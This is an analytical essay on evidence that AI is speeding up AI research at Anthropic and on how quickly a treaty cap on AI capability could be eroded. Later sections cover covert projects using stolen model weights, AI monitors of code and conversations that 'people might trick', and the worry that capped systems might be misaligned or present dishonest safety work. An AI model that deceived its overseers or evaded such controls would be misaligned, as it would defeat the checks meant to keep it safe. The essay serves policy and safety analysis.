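Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

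METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a part in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

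Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the removed parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part of the assessment that matters most for whether the acceleration can continue. Much of the published evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI would probably improve first. Still, METR saw the removed material and used it to reach its conclusions. Mowshowitz adds that the result surprised many forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

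Anthropic told investors that it may soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

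If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and larger training runs. If the training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so speeding up discovery two to three times takes four to nine times the labour.

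Cotra then raises the figure to about 10, because faster progress has already used up more of the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, about 12, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and Cotra says the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

### Discoveries in public

If AI speeds up research this much, the speedup should also appear in public records of discovery. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change in pace around January 2026 and found a very large one in computer security. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI systems demonstrably found at least 18 of them. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly.

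They found a likely acceleration in mathematics, but it was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers nearly doubled between January and July, though more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

They followed long records of improvement in software, including the contest to train a GPT-2-level model, and found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field closest to what r describes. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change for which a language model is credited made it 0.6% faster.

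These records are hard to reconcile with a doubled pace at Anthropic. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent far more on AI in security than elsewhere, or that AI companies keep their best algorithmic discoveries secret. Secrecy seems likely, given what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Anthropic has also limited how much its public models will help develop leading AI systems, so outsiders improving Stockfish or a small language model don't get the same help as Anthropic's staff.

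### Why a faster pace isn't enough

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's assessment, listed other possible explanations, such as Anthropic catching up after lagging, or making an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat.

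Anthropic credited people for the large jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company interviewed the researchers responsible, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. This could be consistent with METR's finding that AI causes most of the acceleration, because that finding concerns the pace in October.

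Even an acceleration that AI did cause need not sustain itself. Staff and chips are still growing, and a weak loop makes that growth go further. Suppose these outside inputs make research effort grow at a rate n, and that each 1% gain in efficiency adds another f% to effort. Effort then grows at n + f × g, where g is the growth rate of efficiency. Once growth is steady, g equals r times the growth of effort, which gives

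g = r × n / (1 − r × f)

The product r × f is the strength of the loop. At a strength of 0.5, efficiency grows twice as fast as it would without AI's help, as long as staff and chips keep growing. If they stopped growing, progress would slow. The acceleration continues without that growth only if the strength is 1 or more.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% per point puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56. At that strength, efficiency would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as without AI. This calculation leaves out growth in training compute, which also makes AI more capable. Their conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself is therefore compatible with METR's finding that progress has doubled.

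A doubled pace could also be temporary, since a one-off jump in research effort loses its effect as the easier ideas run out. Cotra likewise says that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Using the growth rates from OpenAI, and weighting labour and chips equally, staff and computing power raise research effort by about 1.08 log points a year. Holding algorithmic progress at twice its old pace takes twice that growth. If all of the extra growth has to come from AI, AI's multiple on human labour must grow roughly eight- to ninefold every year. A company whose researchers work ten times as fast with AI today would need them to work more than eighty times as fast a year from now.

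AI's contribution to AI research may be able to outrun the diminishing returns, but the reported gains seem to be growing too slowly. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in April, and its staff reported a gain of about twelvefold in the autumn. If the two figures are comparable, which is doubtful, the gain tripled in about seven months, a rate of six- to sevenfold a year. That would be somewhat too slow to sustain a doubled pace and much too slow to raise it further.

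Cotra finds the faster path plausible enough to take seriously, and writes that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. But runaway acceleration and a temporary jump look much the same in their first year. The pace over the next year or two would show which one was happening, especially if METR or someone else with access also recorded how fast staff and computing power grew.

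### The case that the loop is too weak

The technology investor and author Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to produce a runaway. The estimate from company budgets would give a gap of that size if running AI systems took up a tenth of research spending. One more point on the capabilities index would then raise research effort by 1.5 to 3%, compared with the threshold of 15%.

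*Lossy self-improvement*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, accepts that AI now helps to build better AI but argues that friction wastes part of the gain in each round. These losses multiply. If 80% of a better algorithm's benefit reaches the model, 80% of that reaches the researchers' work, and 80% of the extra work turns into new algorithms, only 51% of the original gain comes back. The loop can therefore return much less than the original gain even when no single step loses much. A company's engineers might all honestly report huge gains even though its research is held up by experiments waiting for chips and managers who need time to understand the results.

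Anthropic's recent progress fits poorly with Naam's figure. A loop that is five to ten times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, and by the formula above it would speed up steady progress by only 11 to 25%. The lowest speedup METR would find unsurprising is 30%. Naam could still be right if other causes explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks, or if Anthropic's jump is temporary. A loop with Lambert's kind of losses is consistent with a doubled pace, since a strength of 0.51 roughly doubles the pace of progress.

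Lambert's argument therefore seems stronger, but it applies to the loop as it is now. Friction can fall if AI systems take over the checking and reporting that slow people down, and developers have good reason to let them. Forecasts of when this process will be complete vary widely. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that some AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at 60%.

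The gain from each point on the capabilities index could show whether the friction is falling. Anthropic's reported fourfold gain came over 16 points. If the later rise from fourfold to twelvefold took fewer than about seven points, AI's effect on labour has passed 15% a point. But labour is only part of research effort. If it counts for half, as Cotra assumes, the loop would be over the threshold only if the same rise took no more than three and a half points.

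## How fast a cap on AI capability would be overtaken

Ordinary progress in algorithms can gradually undermine a cap on AI capability, even without runaway AI progress. How long the cap lasts depends on what else the rules forbid. Inspectors could have only months before a breach becomes hard to find if AI systems at the cap are allowed to work on better AI, but they could have decades if most research stops.

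### How better algorithms erode a limit on computation

Proposals for a cap often limit training compute, since chips are easier to count than abilities are to measure. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. MIRI says in its *Summary* (2026) of the plan that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

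*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small, unmonitored set of chips could hardly be used for a banned training run.

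Better algorithms weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After a little over four years, a legal run of 10^24 operations would then produce what takes 10^26 today. Governments could lower the limit to compensate, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) included an article requiring its thresholds to fall as algorithms improved. But a limit that starts at 10^24 would have to fall to 10^22 over that period, and a single H100 can perform 10^22 operations in under four months. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

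They also estimate how small a data centre inspectors could find. Facilities with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear how easily inspectors could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. If breaking a cap takes 10,000 chips today, it would take 100 after a hundredfold gain in efficiency. The time until that gain is therefore roughly how long inspectors have before a breach becomes hard to find.

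If efficiency rose by a steady factor of three a year, governments could lower their limits on a schedule. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. A limit on training runs would probably slow algorithmic progress, however, since much of it depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests a gain of 1.5-fold a year for small models. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take eleven years instead of four.

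### If research effort stops growing

The calculations from here on are illustrations, not forecasts. They start with efficiency growing threefold a year and research effort growing about 2.4-fold a year (0.86 log points), which implies an r of about 1.28.

Suppose a treaty holds research effort at today's level. Companies may replace people who leave but may not add any, and AI systems may do no more research than they do now. With effort fixed, the formula gives the number of years until efficiency has grown by a factor F:

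years = (F^β − 1) / (0.86 × λ)

Here β is λ divided by 1.28. If λ is 0.5, β is about 0.39, and a tenfold gain takes 1.46/0.43, or 3.4 years.

| Rule | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Effort keeps growing | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Effort frozen, λ = 0.5 | 3.4 years | 12 years |
| Effort frozen, λ = 1 | 5.9 years | 42 years |

The freeze does little at first. With λ at 0.5, it delays the first tenfold gain by only 16 months, because researchers are still working through ideas that today's effort can reach. The delay grows as further gains get harder. After ten years, the length of Greenblatt's most ambitious plan, efficiency would have grown 18-fold or 71-fold, depending on λ, compared with 59,000-fold if effort had kept growing. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would then need between about 140 and 560, which inspectors might still be able to find.

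The freeze works better when λ is high. When λ is low, researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, so progress responds weakly to any change in their number. This helps a cap hold when effort rises, but it makes a freeze or a cut in effort less useful. Economists' estimates of λ are mostly below 0.5, which makes limiting the number of researchers a less effective way for a government to slow progress.

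### If capped AI systems do the research

Now suppose the cap limits only what AI systems can do, and companies may use as many human-level systems as their chips can run. AI takes over all AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and algorithmic progress starts at eight times today's pace, Forethought's median estimate of the initial speed-up. Let λ be 0.5 again.

If r is 0.8, β is 0.625, and A^0.125 rises in a straight line. Eight times today's growth rate is about 8.8 log points a year, so after six months

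A^0.125 = 1 + 0.125 × 8.8 × 0.5 = 1.55

Raising 1.55 to the eighth power gives a 33-fold gain. The same method gives the other results in the table, all before any ceiling on efficiency:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain after six months | 33-fold | 81-fold | 330-fold |
| Time to a hundredfold gain | 8.5 months | 6.3 months | 5 months |

When r is 0.8, progress slows from the first day but stays above today's pace for more than six years, during which efficiency would grow 17-million-fold. After just six months, a project that once needed 10,000 chips would need only 300. A value of r below 1 therefore prevents runaway progress but does not by itself make the cap hold.

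A ceiling would help only if it were close. The comparison with the human brain suggested that training a human-level system might eventually take 10,000 times less computation than Forethought assumed. Every gain in the table after six months is far smaller than that.

The initial speed-up again matters more than r. If research began at only twice today's pace, the gain over six months would be roughly threefold whether r was 0.8 or 1.25, compared with 1.7-fold on the current trend.

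Under Tadepalli's proposed limit on efficiency gains, r could be at most 1. Even if governments held r at exactly 1, efficiency would still grow 81-fold in six months.

A waiting period would slow progress more. Suppose companies had to wait six months before using new algorithms to run more or faster AI researchers. Research effort would stay at its starting level, and the gain over those six months would fall from 33-fold to about 8-fold if r is low, and from 330-fold to about 13-fold if r is high. The difference shrinks because each gain can no longer speed up the next. Ord lists enforced pauses and monthly limits on capability gains among the possible restrictions, and Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. But an inspector would have to check what a company does with its own software on its own chips, which is much harder than checking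 what it sells.

### If the cap sits below human level

A lower cap would leave some of the work to people, which limits total research in Tadepalli's model even if AI labour is unlimited. The limit depends on σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At his value of 0.61, the same staff could do at most about 6 times as much research if AI can do half the tasks, and at most about 370 times as much if it can do 90%.

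The effect on the pace of progress is smaller, because larger amounts of research bring more duplication. With λ at 0.5, the pace rises with the square root of research, to at most 2.4 times and 19 times today's. The table assumes that the number of people stays fixed, that today's researchers get no help from AI, and that AI labour then becomes unlimited, so it gives the shortest possible times at an r of 1.28:

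| Share of tasks AI can do | Hundredfold gain, σ = 0 | Hundredfold gain, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 8.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 3.7 years | 7 months |
| All | No limit | No limit |

At human level, AI can do every task, so the supply of people no longer limits research, and only chips, duplicated work and slow experiments do. This makes human level an awkward place for a cap, because it is the lowest level at which AI could do all the safety research people want from it, and also the lowest at which it could do all the research needed to get past the cap.

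Governments could try to preserve the bound by making AI worse at AI research in particular. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives the example of limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. He notes that testers cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a system can do. A law could instead reserve certain research tasks for people even if AI can do them. Reserving a tenth of the tasks would be a strong restriction if σ is near 0 and a weak one if it is 0.61. Companies would also have good reason to reorganise their work to get around it.

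It may also be too late to cap AI at half the tasks. Cotra estimates that AI has multiplied the research labour of Anthropic's staff by about ten. In Tadepalli's model, a tenfold increase requires AI to be able to do at least 59% of the tasks, or 90% if σ is 0. A government that wanted to keep AI below half would have to withdraw systems that companies already use.

Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to come before AI could automate AI research for a related reason. Until then, governments mainly have to watch for new training runs. After that, they also have to check what existing systems are working on, which is more invasive. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing AI did not obviously seem capable enough for this to be a problem. METR's finding that AI has contributed to faster progress at Anthropic suggests that it has since become one.

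### If a small group works in secret

A cap has to hold against people who ignore it. As an informal guess, Scher expects research at the frontier to fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level if an agreement makes it illegal. With λ at 0.5, a project with 1% of the effort still runs at 10% of the speed, because speed changes with the square root of effort. The table gives the time to a tenfold gain when effort falls once and then stays fixed, again with an r of 1.28:

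| λ | Speed with 1% of the effort | Tenfold gain with 1% | Tenfold gain with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 11 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.5 | 10% | 34 years | 11 years |
| 1 | 1% | 590 years | 59 years |

If most researchers in a large field are repeating each other's work, a ban that removes 99% of them removes much less than 99% of the new ideas. The few who evade the ban would therefore produce more new ideas per person than the field did before it.

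These speeds are probably too high for a very small group, since λ is likely to rise as fewer researchers duplicate each other's work. In the earlier example with 100 promising changes, 300 researchers who choose at random try about 95 of them. Three researchers try about three, which is 3% of the larger group's progress, while a constant λ of 0.5 would give 10%. Secret groups also can't pool their results. One project with 10% of the old effort would run at 32% of the old speed, but ten isolated projects with 1% of the effort each would each run at 10%, and many of them would make the same discoveries.

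AI labour would greatly change these numbers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power as today's systems. One per cent of that computing power would run the equivalent of at least 20,000 researchers, several times the roughly 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues count at the top AI companies.

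Suppose a secret project has 1% of the AI labour in the earlier example, where capped systems began at eight times today's pace. With λ at 0.5, it would begin at 80% of today's pace. It would achieve a tenfold gain in about three years if r is 0.8 and 2.3 years if r is 1.25, compared with 34 years for the human project of the same relative size. The project would need the weights, or parameters, of a human-level system and enough chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments. As efficiency improved, it could do the same work with fewer chips, making it harder to find.

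### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's draft would therefore ban some research as well as large training runs. Article VIII covers methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computation it needs, training methods designed to evade the limits, and research into better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research countries must prohibit and which they may allow under supervision. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specific applications would remain legal.

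MIRI narrowed this definition over time. Its earlier *Article VIII* applied to any improvement in the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also covered all computer research into forms of AI other than machine learning. Taken literally, the older wording would cover making an existing chatbot cheaper to run. The newer wording avoids that, but officials would have to decide what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically", often before anyone knows what the research will lead to. A hundred improvements of 5% each would together multiply efficiency by about 130, even though no single one was dramatic.

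Enforcement would rely partly on there being few experts. Scher and colleagues think a few hundred people may be critical to progress at the frontier. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Governments have done similar things before. In the 1990s, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and American law has treated the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946.

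Small experiments are the hardest to police. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would leave such experiments outside the monitored facilities.

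The experiments that matter most may need more equipment. Many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale, so a secret group would have to test its results on a large computer before relying on them. Scher suggests inspectors review the code for every large training run on monitored chips and reject methods that nobody had used before the ban. A group could still discover a better algorithm in secret, but using it in any of the world's largest data centres would risk detection.

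Scher's catalogue has 28 measures, and he thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be best at exposing secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American financial regulator that gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies that declare their work, he prefers AI systems that read code and conversations and pass only suspected violations to human inspectors. People might trick those systems, and the method gives high confidence only if it covers nearly all the relevant chips.

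He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI becomes good at research before an agreement begins, because a covert project would then need only chips. Until AI is that capable, the project would also need rare experts, who could be interviewed or might inform on it.

Such powers would also be easy to abuse. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and damage to legitimate research. Chan and colleagues point out that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more than their agreement would. That reply holds only if superintelligence is close and the agreement would prevent it. Otherwise, the surveillance would remain without the benefit meant to justify it.

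There is some historical support for doubting that a cap would hold. The United States restricted the spread of encryption by classifying it as a military item, but relaxed those controls in 1996 and lifted most of the rest for retail and open-source software in 2000. Like AI algorithms, encryption had large commercial uses and anyone could copy the software. Nuclear secrecy has lasted longer, but a bomb also needs materials that are hard to make. A ban on AI research would probably depend similarly on controlling chips.

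A ban could have a large effect without detecting every violation. Investors would avoid illegal research, companies would stop hiring for it and most scientists would obey the law. If human effort fell to 10% of today's level and λ were 0.5, a hundredfold gain would take 37 years. The ban would be weakest against a government that secretly ran its own project, since that government could offer its scientists money and protection from the law.

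### Alignment research slows down too

The reasons to expect progress past a cap to slow also apply to alignment research. This matters because people who want a plateau expect alignment researchers to use the time well. Nobody has a good measure of progress in alignment. As an illustration, if it followed the same curve as algorithmic efficiency with effort frozen and λ at 0.5, the first three years of a ten-year plateau would bring half of the plateau's doublings.

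This weakens the case for a very long plateau, but less than it seems to, because effort on alignment could grow, particularly if a ban on capability research frees thousands of skilled people. If alignment effort grew tenfold, three years would bring as much progress as nine and a half years at the old level. The field may also be too young to have used up its easiest ideas.

The symmetry weakens a cap most when capability research is unrestricted. Both kinds of research then get more AI labour as efficiency improves, and if they respond to it equally, alignment does not advance relative to capability. The systems in use stay at the cap, but knowledge of how to build stronger ones grows as fast as knowledge of how to make them safe. Alignment researchers gain only if governments later lift the cap slowly, or if the rules restrict capability research but not alignment research. The second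 option requires officials to tell the two apart, which is difficult when a better training method can make a model both safer and more capable.

AI labour may help capabilities research more than safety research. Chan and colleagues note that AI research has many clear measures of success, so AI systems can quickly test whether a change worked. A researcher trying to find out whether a model would deceive people has no such measure. Ord expects AI's self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction, since safety also depends on companies deliberating and on society understanding what is happening. AI can still do some safety research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, without human help, found better solutions to a safety research problem than people had.

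Diminishing returns make each extra year less valuable for ordinary research, but they do not shorten safety work that has to run for a fixed time. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending a halt is that alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they meet. No number of AI researchers can produce a five-year record in one year. Training a new model takes months, so when labour becomes abundant, capability research can speed up much more than this kind of safety work. A plateau is useful because it gives the slower work time to finish.

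The disagreement about MIRI's plan is largely about how much capable AI would contribute during the pause. Some critics think a ban on AI research would slow alignment research too. They would rather let AI advance to the most capable level that people can still control, and use it to study the systems that come next. Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment for superintelligence, and that stronger systems would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous. They add that the early systems might themselves be misaligned, and that people would struggle to be confident that the systems' work was honest. A cap at human level is a compromise between these positions, but it works only if AI at that level can help with the hard parts of alignment.

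### How stable a plateau could be

The case for a stable plateau is strongest when governments monitor all large groups of chips, ban research on more capable AI and check that the AI systems in declared data centres are not doing such research. In this scenario, frontier research falls to between 1% and 10% of its old level, and people do almost all of what remains. A hundredfold gain in efficiency then takes between 37 and 118 years with λ at 0.5, and between 15 and 30 years even with λ at 0.3. Secret researchers would also lack the large computers needed to see the benefits of the most valuable algorithms. On these assumptions, a ten-year plateau looks achievable, and diminishing returns help it last.

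The case against it starts by disputing the assumption that people do the secret research. Scher says that AI companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, so a government could steal the weights of a human-level system and run many copies. With 1% of the AI labour in the earlier example, a hundredfold gain takes seven years if r is 0.8 and a little over four if r is 1.25. With 10%, it takes between 16 and 27 months. Using AI instead of human researchers shortens the time by a factor of at least 16, while the choice between these values of r changes it by a factor of less than two.

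A country could also leave the agreement openly. MIRI's draft allows the world's AI chips to keep running, so a government that withdrew would already have the equipment it needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and say that if countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose not to propose this destruction because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Some critics of the draft report that such agreements often broke down in their war games.

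A cap that covers only some countries fails sooner, because developers elsewhere can catch up without a feedback loop or a secret laboratory. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

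Both cases therefore depend on whether governments can keep human-level AI from doing forbidden research, and the value of r matters less than in the debate about runaway progress. Governments would have the best chance if they acted before such systems became widespread. Companies would have to protect the systems' weights from theft and stop publishing them, and inspectors would have to monitor nearly all the chips that could run them. If a company has already released a human-level system for anyone to download, a secret project doesn't have to steal the weights, and a later agreement can control only the chips.
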